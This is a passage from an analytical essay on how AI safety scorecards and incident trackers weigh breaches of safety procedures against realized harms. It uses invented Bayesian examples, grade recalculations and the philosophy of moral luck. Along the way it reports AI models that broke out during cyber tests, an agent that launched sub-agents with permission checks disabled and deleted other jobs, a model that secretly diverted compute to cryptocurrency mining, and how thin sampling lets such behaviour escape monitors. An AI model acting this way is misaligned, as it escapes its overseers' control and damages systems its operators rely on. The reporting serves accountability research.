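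A bound of one in 17,000 gives little assurance about weapons of mass destruction, where one capable person is enough, though it would be excellent for most products. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in a million people in such jobs has both the wish and the skill to build a biological weapon with a model's help. The chance that the 50,000 included at least one of them is about 5%, so even a perfect search would find nobody 95% of the time. If the company left the gap open for ten years and a new group of 50,000 passed through each year, the chance of at least one such person would be about 39%.

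Imperfect detection weakens the result further. If the search would have caught only half of the misusers, the bound doubles to 6 in 50,000. The contractors also presumably didn't know about the gap, so none of them had taken the job because of it. Attackers look for weak points, so misuse could be far more common among people who had heard about the gap than among people who came across it by chance.

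The clean search is strong evidence against widespread misuse. If 1% of contractors had been misusing the models, that would have been about 500 people, and Anthropic could hardly have missed them all. But nobody expected misuse on that scale, and the search is only weak evidence against the rarer misuse that led Anthropic to build the filters.

The revised rating is therefore better evidence of how serious the lapse was than the clean search is. Anthropic was right to raise its estimate of the risk after learning that no harm had occurred. In the nuclear program, likewise, a missing pump counts against a plant even if nobody needed it.

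### Carelessness and candor

The rest of the forecast is about the company. How much more suspicious should an outsider become after learning of a breach? Bayes' rule gives an answer if one is willing to supply some numbers. **All the numbers in this example are invented.**

Suppose that 20% of developers are careless and 80% are careful, and that an outsider can't tell which is which. Over a few years, careless developers show a breach 60% of the time and careful ones 20% of the time. Out of 100 developers, 20 are careless, of whom 12 show a breach, and 80 are careful, of whom 16 do. If a developer shows a breach, the chance that it is careless is therefore

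12 / (12 + 16) ≈ 43%.

One breach has roughly doubled the suspicion, though the developer is still more likely to be careful than careless.

This assumes that every breach comes to light. In reality the public mostly learns about breaches because a company looked for them and published what it found, as Anthropic did. So suppose instead that every careless developer commits a breach, but that only 30% of them find and publish it. Careful developers commit one only 60% of the time but find and publish five in six of them, so that 50% publish a breach. Now 6 of the 20 careless developers have published a breach, along with 40 of the 80 careful ones, and the chance that a developer with a published breach is careless is

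6 / (6 + 40) ≈ 13%.

The published breach has made the developer look better than it did before, even though careless developers commit more breaches.

Under the same invented figures, a developer that publishes nothing becomes slightly more likely to be careless. If an outsider exposes a breach that the company had not published, that likelihood rises steeply, because 70% of careless developers have such a breach and only 10% of careful ones do. This assumes that outsiders are equally likely to expose a breach at either kind of developer.

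| What the outsider learns | Share of careless developers | Share of careful developers | Chance that this one is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 20% |
| A breach, if all breaches come to light | 60% | 20% | 43% |
| A breach that the company published | 30% | 50% | 13% |
| No published breach | 70% | 50% | 26% |
| An unpublished breach that someone else exposed | 70% | 10% | 64% |

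The ratio between the two middle columns is the important figure, and for AI developers it could be above or below one. Raters who disagree about whether to punish self-reported breaches may simply have different guesses about this ratio. Someone who thinks all the big companies search their systems about equally hard should count a disclosed breach against the company that reports it. If instead some search hard and others hardly look, disclosure is a good sign. The Next Web notes that no rival of Anthropic has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, which one would expect whether Anthropic were unusually careless or unusually open.

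Carelessness matters to a forecaster only if it leads to harm. Suppose a careless developer has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident next year and a careful one has a 2% chance. Before learning of any breach, an outsider would put the chance at 3.6%. The first kind of breach raises that estimate to about 5.4%, and the published one lowers it to about 3.0%. Even though the example assumes careless developers are five times as likely to cause a serious accident, these shifts are small because one breach is weak evidence of carelessness and carelessness is only part of what causes accidents.

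The example also leaves out the danger from the breach itself. If a company discloses that its weapons filters have been off for a year and are still off, the disclosure may be evidence of its honesty, but the missing filters remain dangerous, and a forecaster has to count both effects. Anthropic had closed its gap before it published, so a forecaster mostly had to consider the possibility of other gaps.

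### Evidence from AI developers

No study appears to test whether AI developers with more breaches go on to cause more harm. Such a study would need a list of breaches that doesn't depend on developers reporting their own, a list of later harms, and some measure of exposure, and none of these exists. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes the investigation and analysis of AI incidents as still immature.

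There are also too few companies to detect a link reliably. Suppose developers with a breach cause a serious accident in 10% of years and those without a breach in 5%, a large difference. A researcher would need about 430 company-years of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The twelve companies that Williams and Freund counted would have fewer than 40 company-years in total, even if all had adopted their safety frameworks in September 2023.

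In some cases, a lapse did come before harm. Unauthorized internet access preceded OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment for its own break-ins. But as with the refinery at Texas City, we know about these lapses because investigators looked for them after the harm, and nobody has counted the misconfigured tests in which nothing happened.

Even for those break-ins, the rate per run with unintended internet access is uncertain. Mowshowitz took the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's first review to be the runs in which a model had such access, while the letter from Rep. Casar's office describes them as the runs reviewed. If Mowshowitz is right, three break-ins would be about one in 47,000 runs with access. If only a small fraction of the runs had access, the rate was much higher, and a misconfiguration of this kind is a stronger warning.

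Harm can also reveal a lapse, which makes lapses look more predictive than they are. In another incident from the August report, which rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of sensitive computers. The agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. The missing monitoring was discovered because of the deletion. Anthropic believes that the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because it kept no monitoring record. If the agent had deleted nothing, the missing monitoring might never have been discovered, and no list of harmless breaches would include it. A researcher comparing known lapses with known harms would therefore overestimate how often they occur together.

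Sparse monitoring has the same effect. According to Rud.is, Anthropic's monitor read only 0.2% of the category of traffic in which the break-ins happened. If the monitor picks exchanges at random at that rate, a model has to misbehave in about 1,500 of them for the monitor to have a 95% chance of reading at least one. Short-lived lapses will mostly go unnoticed, and the lapses that are noticed will tend to be those that lasted long or caused damage.

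Other industries got past this problem through scheduled inspections and thorough reporting. Inspectors visit coal mines every quarter, whether or not there has been an accident. Aviation's reporting systems are good enough that one study could estimate that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife were reported. Nobody could produce such a figure for AI. The nearest equivalent at Anthropic is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not requested one for the August report, and Mowshowitz advised it to do so next time.

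## How scorecards and incident trackers judge the same events

AI developers have no equivalent of a coal mine's quarterly inspections, so people compare them using scorecards and incident trackers. Scorecards mostly grade precautions and trackers record harms, so neither is well suited to covering a breach of procedure that hurt nobody.

### What the scorecards grade

Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch because he worried that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and he graded companies on what they were doing to prevent one. In the July 2025 version, each company's total was the weighted average of its scores in seven categories.

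| Category | Weight | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 32% | 1% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 37% | 0% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 32% | 28% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
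| Weighted total | 100% | 27% | 17% | 3% |

Scheming means that a model pretends to share its developer's goals while subverting safety measures to gain power. Risk assessment supplied about 12 of Anthropic's 27 points (0.27 × 44). xAI got more than 2 of its 3 points for sharing information about risks.

The scorecard has no category for realized harm, so Adam Raine's death could not have lowered OpenAI's 17% score. That makes some sense for a scorecard about catastrophes, since none has happened yet and a chatbot's record with teenagers may be a poor guide to how its developer would handle a scheming model.

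More surprisingly, no category counts broken promises. Stein-Perlman listed those on a separate, unscored page of integrity incidents. He explained in AI Lab Watch's *New page* that he had wanted to compare the companies there too, but gave up because he had little confidence in his overall judgments. He also thought readers could easily make too much of the length of a company's section, though he was willing to give Google DeepMind a little credit for its short one.

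Stein-Perlman also had doubts about the scored part, and called its weights and many of its scores judgment calls. After the scorecard launched in May 2025, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site displayed so many numbers if its author didn't feel great about them. Stein-Perlman replied in the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that the numbers were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot of real information. Another reader asked what a score of 50% or 100% meant.

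Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, adding that he might return or hand it to someone else.

The Future of Life Institute dates its latest ratings to July 2026. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in risk management, more narrowly rates companies' published safety frameworks on how they identify, analyze and treat risks and assign responsibility for them. Because SaferAI mainly rates the written policy, a company could break a good one without its rating falling much.

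The institute's own AI Safety Index covers more ground. Its fourth edition came out in July 2026 and was still the current one on the Future of Life Institute's home page in early December. Staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, sorted it under 37 indicators and gave it to seven reviewers. The reviewers graded each company in six domains, though not every reviewer graded every domain:

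- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

The institute averages the reviewers' grades for a company in each of six domains, then weights the domains equally to get its overall grade. Within a domain, each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters.

None of the 37 indicators specifically measures whether a company followed its own safety framework. The risk assessment domain covers the tests a company ran and explicitly excludes its stated commitments. The safety frameworks domain covers what the framework contains. One indicator comes fairly close, but it concerns a pledge companies made in Seoul in 2024 to write such a framework.

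The Index and AI Lab Watch both ranked Anthropic first in July 2025. AI Lab Watch ranked Google DeepMind above OpenAI, and Meta above xAI, while the Index reversed both pairs. Their agreement on Anthropic is weaker evidence than it looks because the Index uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and AI Lab Watch's list of technical research for existential safety, although the Index's own reviewers do the scoring.

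Critics also question the panel. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the Index penalizes developers who release their models openly. Mistral has a point, because one indicator measures whether a company stops people from training the safeguards out of its models, which is hard to prevent once the model is on other people's computers. But Mistral's model also did worst on all four groups of safety benchmarks that the institute used, and open developers can score well on those. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that releases its frontier models openly, came first on one of them, AIR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses requests it should refuse.

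### How harms moved the Index's grades

The institute describes the Current Harms domain as covering outcomes rather than commitments, but most of the domain's nine indicators aren't about people who were harmed. Four are groups of benchmarks that test, for example, whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Another three concern protection against retraining, watermarks on AI-made content and users' privacy. One of the two indicators the institute added in 2026 covers military use.

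The other new indicator, Major Safety Incidents & Response, lists publicly reported cases of "serious potential or actual harm" and what the company did about them. If a reviewer weighted the nine indicators equally, this one would make up less than 2% (1/9 of 1/6) of the overall grade. The reviewers' comments suggest that some gave it much more weight.

The list mixes different kinds of incidents. OpenAI's entries include Raine, the Tumbler Ridge shooting and a South Korean case in which prosecutors say a woman asked ChatGPT about lethal drug combinations before poisoning three men. Alibaba's entry describes a model that, during training, opened a hidden connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency, until the company's firewall flagged the traffic. Mistral's entry is a theft of its source code by hackers, which harmed Mistral itself. The institute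 doesn't adjust for the number of users, so OpenAI's list is presumably long partly because so many people use ChatGPT.

The grades for Current Harms over three editions, from July 2025 (Future of Life Institute) through December 2025 (Future of Life Institute) to July 2026, were:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | B | C- | C |
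| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- |
| xAI | D+ | F | F |

xAI's grade had already fallen from D+ to F by December, weeks before users began using Grok on a large scale to undress people in images. Those images therefore can't have caused the fall, though reviewers cited them to explain xAI's latest F.

Current Harms scores also explain little of xAI's drop from fourth place to seventh. Its overall score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 on a scale where an A is 4.0. xAI already had an F in Current Harms, which covers anything below 0.7, so it could have lost at most 0.7 in that domain, or less than 0.12 overall. The remaining 0.40 or more came from other domains. Governance fell from D to F, and information sharing fell from C to D in the first edition for which xAI did not return the institute's survey.

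The images probably did keep xAI from recovering. On the benchmarks, xAI's Grok 4.3 was about as good as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Benchmark group | Grok 4.3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Center for AI Safety average (lower is better) | 47.1 | 57.7 |

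Google got a C and xAI an F, a gap of at least 1.3 points that the benchmarks can't explain. Google has a strong watermark and xAI apparently has none, but no reviewer seems likely to take off more than a full grade for that. Realized harm must account for a good part of the gap.

OpenAI's case is less clear. Its grade fell from B to C- between July and December 2025, and the Raines sued it that August. Anthropic's and Google's grades also fell in the December edition, though by less, so stricter grading or different evidence may explain some of OpenAI's drop. OpenAI then rose to a C in the first edition to include the incident indicator, although reviewers cited the Raine case against it, particularly the family's claim that it had removed safeguards over time. Strong test results seem to have made up for this, since GPT-5.5 had the second-best score, or close to it, on three of the four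 benchmark groups.

The deadliest event on the list is under Anthropic's name. The Washington Post reported that the US military may have used Claude in selecting targets when it struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, where 175 to 180 people died. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this. The institute's reviewers criticized the company's "questionable military engagements" but still gave it a B-, the best grade of the nine companies. The number of deaths doesn't determine the grade, which is reasonable when nobody has established what part the system played. But the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential and doesn't publish scores for individual indicators, so readers can't tell how much any harm counted.

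### What the trackers record

Human editors at the AI Incident Database decide whether each submitted document, such as a news article or a court filing, describes a new event. If it does, the editor writes a short neutral record naming the alleged developer, the organization or person using the system, those harmed and the system itself. If the event is already in the database, the editor attaches the document to the existing record. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response doesn't create a second incident.

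The AI Incident Database groups the Grok images into a single record, Incident 1329, with 28 reports attached, including The Guardian's *Elon Musk's Grok AI generates images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (2026). It lists Adam Raine's death as Incident 1192, titled *16-Year-Old Allegedly Received Suicide Method Guidance from ChatGPT Before Death*.

The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automated. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models made by OpenAI then classify which events are incidents or hazards, write a title and summary for each, and compare it with similar entries to avoid duplicates. GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine talked to, confirms the classification, though there is no sign that this helped OpenAI.

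The monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. A scandal that stays in the news for weeks can therefore become many incidents. The monitor has at least eight entries from January 2026 about the Grok images. The first, OECD's *Grok AI Generates Sexualized Images of Minors* (2026), is dated January 2. Two more, OECD's *Grok AI Generates Harmful Sexualized Deepfake Images, Triggers International Investigations* (2026) and OECD's *EU Investigates Grok AI for Generating Illegal Deepfake Child Sexual Abuse Content* (2026), are both dated January 5.

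The OECD's monitor has at least two entries on Adam Raine's death. It added *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) when his parents sued, and *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) when his mother campaigned for new legislation the following April.

The database has one record each for xAI's images and Raine's death, while the monitor has at least four times as many records for the images as for the death. Neither ratio means much, because the database's single record for the images covers up to millions of pictures and an unknown number of victims. The monitor's count mostly measures how long journalists kept publishing new angles on the story.

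The two also differ in how carefully they describe disputed facts. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to separate allegations from established facts, and the database's title for the Raine case contains "allegedly". The monitor's first entry on the case also describes allegations, but its second presents as fact that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and failed to trigger safety protocols. OpenAI disputes this, and no court has ruled on it.

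OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) gives a figure of about 3 million images from December 29 to January 9, which matches the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate. But the Center had not determined whether the people pictured consented, so its evidence doesn't support the word "non-consensual." The OECD labels these summaries as AI-generated and says it doesn't verify the news reports behind them.

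Neither tracker can be used to grade companies soundly. They don't measure exposure, and they depend on what journalists and submitters notice, which favors companies that few people write about. The database shows how many incidents each company appears in, but Atherton and McGregor caution that these counts reflect current tagging practice and may change after a cleanup, and that an entry does not prove fault.

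Both trackers also lack a standard field for whether the developer followed its own safety procedures, which limits their use for comparing breaches with harms. For example, OECD's *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets* reports that another xAI product, a coding tool, copied users' entire projects to cloud storage, including passwords, even when users had told it to leave certain files alone. The entry's fields list the people affected, the kinds of harm and the OECD principles at stake, such as privacy. They show that users' rights were violated, but not whether xAI had promised to prevent this.

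### Six cases compared

The table below compares how four instruments treat six cases. AI Lab Watch was last updated in mid-September 2025, and the Index considered evidence up to June 3, 2026, so several cases came too late for one or both. The tracker columns give the actual entries for the Grok images and Raine, and for the other four cases, the category that follows from each tracker's definitions.

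| Case | AI Lab Watch | AI Safety Index | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | No category; Stein-Perlman criticized it in a post | Not on the incident list | Issue at most | Hazard at most |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | After cutoff | Not on the incident list | Issue at most | Hazard at most |
| Anthropic's classifier gap (disclosed August 2026) | After cutoff | After cutoff | Issue at most | Hazard at most |
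| Grok images (December 2025 to January 2026) | After cutoff | On the list; cited against xAI | Incident 1329 | At least eight entries |
| Raine (lawsuit August 2025) | No category | On the list; cited against OpenAI | Incident 1192 | At least two entries |
| Cyber-test break-ins (disclosed July to September 2026) | After cutoff | After cutoff | Qualifies as an incident | Qualifies as an incident |

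Someone who consulted all four instruments would easily find the two cases in which users were harmed. The three breaches without known harm are much easier to miss, because even when they fall within an instrument's period and scope, they lead at most to a hazard entry or a critical blog post.

xAI's broken limit on lying shows how little the Index has to do with promises. MASK, the test behind that limit, is one of the benchmarks in the Current Harms domain. The Center for AI Safety measured Grok 4.3 at 48.3%, again just inside xAI's limit of one half. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.8% and Mistral Large 3 scored 58.6%. Both would have broken xAI's rule if Google or Mistral had adopted it, but neither had, so neither committed a breach. Reviewers see the three scores side by side, with nothing to show that one company had promised a limit. That may be a fair way to compare models. But it ignores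 the fact that xAI had earlier released a model well above a line it had drawn itself.

Some of the Index's criticism relates to the Grok Code Fast 1 case. One reviewer called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding", and the institute's recommendations criticize the lack of a procedure connecting a crossed threshold to release decisions. These criticisms concern how xAI wrote its policy, and would apply even if it had never exceeded a limit. xAI's grade for safety frameworks fell from D+ to D, a small change that could have had many causes.

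OpenAI's grade for safety frameworks stayed at C+ after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The reviewers objected that the framework lets OpenAI's leaders overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and that outside tests of its newest model finished only after broad use inside the company. The second objection and the missing safeguard both concern the stage when staff are already using a model and outsiders can't see what is happening. But the objection is about testing, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI was obliged to have the safeguard.

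The scorecards missed the classifier gap because they rely mainly on public information and on what companies tell their evaluators. In July 2025, when AI Lab Watch gave Anthropic 12% for preventing misuse, the highest score of any company, Anthropic's filters had not been running on contractors' conversations for about two months. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's report credited Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters of the same type, as a constructive attempt at safety. Anthropic disclosed the gap the following month. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

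The break-ins during cyber tests also became public after the Index's cutoff. A new edition would probably list them, because the incident indicator covers potential harm and reviewers have already assessed a similar case, Alibaba's cryptocurrency episode, in which a model also acted outside the company's control during internal use. Reviewers would then have to decide how much credit Anthropic and OpenAI deserve for disclosing the break-ins. They were generous to Alibaba, which one reviewer said had "properly addressed" its incident.

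### Giving harms half the grade

Someone who thinks harm to users should count for more could raise the weight of Current Harms from one sixth to one half, leaving the other five domains one tenth each.

The simplest way is to convert the published letters to numbers. The Index uses the American scale, on which a C is 2.0, a C- is 1.7, a D+ is 1.3, a D is 1.0, a D- is 0.7 and an F is 0. Meta has a D- in Current Harms and D+, C-, F, D+ and D+ elsewhere. The other five average 1.12, so its new score is

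0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1.12 = 0.91.

Alibaba has a C- in Current Harms and averages 0.48 elsewhere, so it gets

0.5 × 1.7 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 1.09,

and passes Meta.

The institute appears to round scores down when it converts them to letter grades, since it gives OpenAI's 2.28 as a C although a C+ starts at 2.3. A D- could therefore be anything from 0.7 to just under 1.0, and the rounding errors add up across each company's six letter grades.

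The published overall scores, which have two decimals, remove most of this error. Let *S* be a company's overall score and *h* its unrounded score in Current Harms. Its six domain scores add up to 6*S*, so the other five average (6*S* − *h*)/5. Giving harms half the weight yields

*h*/2 + (6*S* − *h*)/10 = 0.6*S* + 0.4*h*.

Only *h* is still uncertain, and its letter grade limits it to a narrow range. For Meta, *S* is 1.32 and *h* lies between 0.7 and 1.0, so the new score is between 1.07 and 1.19.

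| Company | Published score | Current Harms | Harms at one half, from letters alone | Harms at one half, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | 2.61 | 2.68–2.80 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.06 | 2.17–2.29 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 1.97 | 2.01–2.13 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | C- | 1.09 | 1.20–1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | 1.02 | 1.21–1.33 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | 0.91 | 1.07–1.19 |
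| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | 0.42 | 0.56–0.68 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.27 | 0.39–0.67 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.07 | 0.20–0.48 |

If Current Harms makes up half of the grade, Alibaba and Z.ai both rank above Meta, which they overtake at a weight of roughly 40%. They would still be ahead even if rounding favored Meta as much as it could have, though Alibaba's lead would be only about 0.01. DeepSeek probably passes xAI, but their ranges overlap. The top three keep their order, and Anthropic stays first at any weight because it has the best grade in Current Harms and the best average in the other domains.

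Leaving out harms would help xAI. Its average in the other five domains is between 0.64 and 0.78, about the same as those of Alibaba and Z.ai, which now score clearly higher overall. Harms therefore affect the lower half of the Index's ranking, where little else separates the companies.

The grades and incident records do not show that Alibaba and Z.ai have hurt fewer people than Meta has. Alibaba's model had the best HELM Safety score, at 0.98, while the institute had no results for Meta's model on any of the four benchmark groups, so Meta's grade may be lower partly because of missing data. Reviewers also counted a $375 million jury verdict against Meta, but the jury had found that the company misled consumers about the safety of its platforms, which are mainly social media. The Chinese companies may have few incidents on record only because fewer people reported on them.

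The institute warns that Current Harms probably understates the extent of harm, and it quotes a reviewer who called the domain "not a fully representative assessment". Tripling the domain's weight triples the influence of its benchmarks as well as that of the deaths. To see how the ranking would look if realized harm made up half of it, the institute would have to grade the incidents separately and account for how many people use each product.

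Nobody can do even this rough calculation for breaches, because no domain measures them. Giving the safety frameworks domain more weight would mostly reward well-written policies. Anthropic's grade in that domain rose from C+ to B- in the same edition where a reviewer accused the company of undermining safety frameworks everywhere by retreating from its promise to pause.

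## Arguments for giving breaches or harms more weight

If the Future of Life Institute added a domain for broken promises to its Index, reviewers would still have to decide how much weight to give it. People who want breaches to outweigh harms usually argue that we should judge developers on what they control, that luck partly decides whether anyone gets hurt, and that some harms are too large to wait for them to happen. Their opponents point to what victims are owed and to how little a company's own rules may be worth.

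Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, help to test these arguments. They have equally capable models and the same number of users, and through the same careless mistake each leaves its filter against biological weapons off for a year. By chance, nobody who wants to make a weapon signs up with Alder, but one such person signs up with Birch, gets help that the filter would have blocked, and kills twenty people.

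### Fault and luck

Neither company chose its users' intentions, so it seems unfair to blame one more than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the general idea behind this the Control Principle, which says that we can judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on factors under their control.

Ordinary judgments don't follow the principle. In *Moral Luck* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Nagel describes a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death, but if no child appears, he will blame himself only for slight negligence, although he was equally negligent in both cases. Nagel called this moral luck, a term Bernard Williams had introduced a few years earlier.

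Nagel thought that we judge this way for more reasons than that a bad result upsets us. Someone who has left a baby in a filling bath knows, while running up the stairs, that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it hasn't. Nagel suggested that in such cases we blame people roughly in proportion to their fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. Taken literally, this would mean that Alder deserves no blame, since it caused no harm, but Nagel thought that even the lucky driver deserved some. He also found this way of judging hard to defend and doubted that the problem had a solution.

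According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Zimmerman distinguishes how much a person is responsible for from how blameworthy they are. This distinction seems the best answer for Alder and Birch. Birch is responsible for twenty deaths and Alder for none, but a rater grading how carefully the two companies work has no reason to grade them differently.

But luck also affects breaches. Nagel pointed out that a man who became a concentration camp officer might have led a harmless life if he had emigrated to Argentina. Similarly, a developer whose models never come near a dangerous threshold never has to choose between a safeguard and a launch date, so a clean record may only mean that its models are weak. Still, a company has much more control over whether its filters are running than over who signs up.

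Luck is also a weaker reason to discount harms when they are common. If a chatbot's design can be expected to injure 400 users a year, chance alone will typically move the total by about 20 in either direction (the square root of 400), so the total is good evidence about the design. An attack expected once in a century probably won't happen this year even at a careless company, so a year without one is weak evidence that the company is careful.

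### How outcomes distort judgment

Raters may give outcomes more weight than they intend to. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated this bias in five experiments. Twenty years later, Dillon and Tinsley's readers showed the same bias when they judged a spacecraft manager by whether his mission survived.

In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70.

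Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their study whether outcomes should count in judging a decision. Seven said no, but all seven showed outcome bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, yet all four had rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

Participants might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, so another experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. In a further experiment, 29 people predicted physicians' future competence. They rated physicians whose patients had done well about 3 points out of 100 higher, although they knew that hospital staff performed the operations.

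The last experiment asked 111 students whether they would let another student gamble on their behalf. The other student drew a card from one of two decks, and both students won $20 if it was red. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the other student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red deck. After two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let that student decide and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the student who lost had reasoned better, because a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to switch and a red card is a reason to stay.

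The original experiments were small, but the main result has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The gap in ratings of the decision between success and failure was larger than in the original, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. It was 0.64 even among people who said outcomes shouldn't count.

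Outcomes can still be relevant despite these results. Baron and Hershey told participants everything the decision maker knew. They accepted that a bad outcome can be fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge knows less than the decision maker, especially if the decision maker has a reason to deceive. People who rate AI developers are usually in this position. If a rater knew only that both companies had left a filter off and that people had died only at Birch, it would be reasonable to suspect that Birch's gap was wider or easier to find.

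Once the rater knows that the two gaps were the same, the deaths are mostly evidence about attackers. Suppose that people who want such weapons turn up at a company of this size either once in ten years or once in a hundred, and that both rates are equally likely. After a year in which one turns up at Birch and none at Alder, the higher rate is about 90% likely. The chance that one will turn up next year rises from about 5% to about 9% at each company, so Alder's rating should fall because of what happened at Birch.

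### Punishment as a lottery

Criminal law takes outcomes into account. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), David Lewis imagines two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy and are equally determined to kill. Dee kills his enemy and Dum misses. The law punishes Dee for murder but gives Dum a short sentence for attempted murder. Lewis could find no good reason for the difference. The men are equally wicked and equally dangerous, and a harsher penalty for success adds no deterrence, because someone who attempts a murder doesn't separately choose whether to succeed.

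Lewis thought success was too rough a sign that an attempt was more wholehearted. Even if older criminals were on average more wholehearted than younger ones, we wouldn't sentence people by age. The same objection applies to a rater who takes Birch's deaths as proof of greater carelessness without looking at the two companies' records.

He then proposed a new justification. A court could sentence a would-be killer to the same risk of death that he imposed on his victim. If the risk was 80%, he would draw from eight short straws and two long ones, and die if he drew a short one. People who imposed equal risks would face equal odds, so in one sense the court would treat them alike. Courts can rarely measure such risks, but they could restage the crime and execute the criminal if the victim's stand-in died, which would reproduce the odds. More simply, they could let the original crime serve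 as the draw and execute the criminal if his victim died. Lewis argued that existing law amounts to this. He thought that it was probably unjust, but couldn't explain why.

Nobody can measure how much risk a missing filter adds each day, which is a surprisingly good argument for making companies pay according to harm. Suppose that Alder's and Birch's gaps each carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. A regulator who knew those figures could fine each company the expected loss, $10 million. A court could instead charge the full $10 billion to whichever company suffers the attack. It would need to know only the damage, and each company would still face an expected cost of $10 million beforehand. The argument doesn't carry over to scorecards, because their readers want to know which company is more careful, and a difference in harm that comes from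 luck can't show that.

### Harms too large to wait for

The lottery also fails when the loser can't pay. According to Gallagher, OpenAI was worth $730 billion in early 2026. If one of its models helped to start a pandemic that did $5 trillion of damage, the company could pay for only about a seventh, so it would have too little reason to be careful. A rating based only on realized harm has a similar weakness because the worst mark would come only after the disaster, and this is the best reason to mark Alder down now.

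Critics can answer that nobody knows how likely such disasters are. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic switched on its weapons safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomized trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high either. A rater who multiplies a guessed probability by a guessed death toll can make almost any breach look terrible. A one-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths comes to ten expected deaths, half of Birch's toll, and a one-in-10,000 chance comes to a hundred.

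That is a good reason to distrust precise weights, but a risk of uncertain size can still be large. The argument also applies only to some breaches. It justifies treating a missing weapons filter as very serious, but not a test that finished three days late or a high rate of lying about mammoths.

### The case for harms

The families of Birch's victims have a claim on Birch. Alder's users can complain that the company endangered them, but under American negligence law they would generally get nothing, because a plaintiff has to show actual damage.

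Someone who gives breaches more weight can say that this is a matter for the courts, and that Birch can owe the families money without having behaved worse than Alder. Nagel thought that holding people responsible for bad luck might be useful in law but seemed irrational as a moral position.

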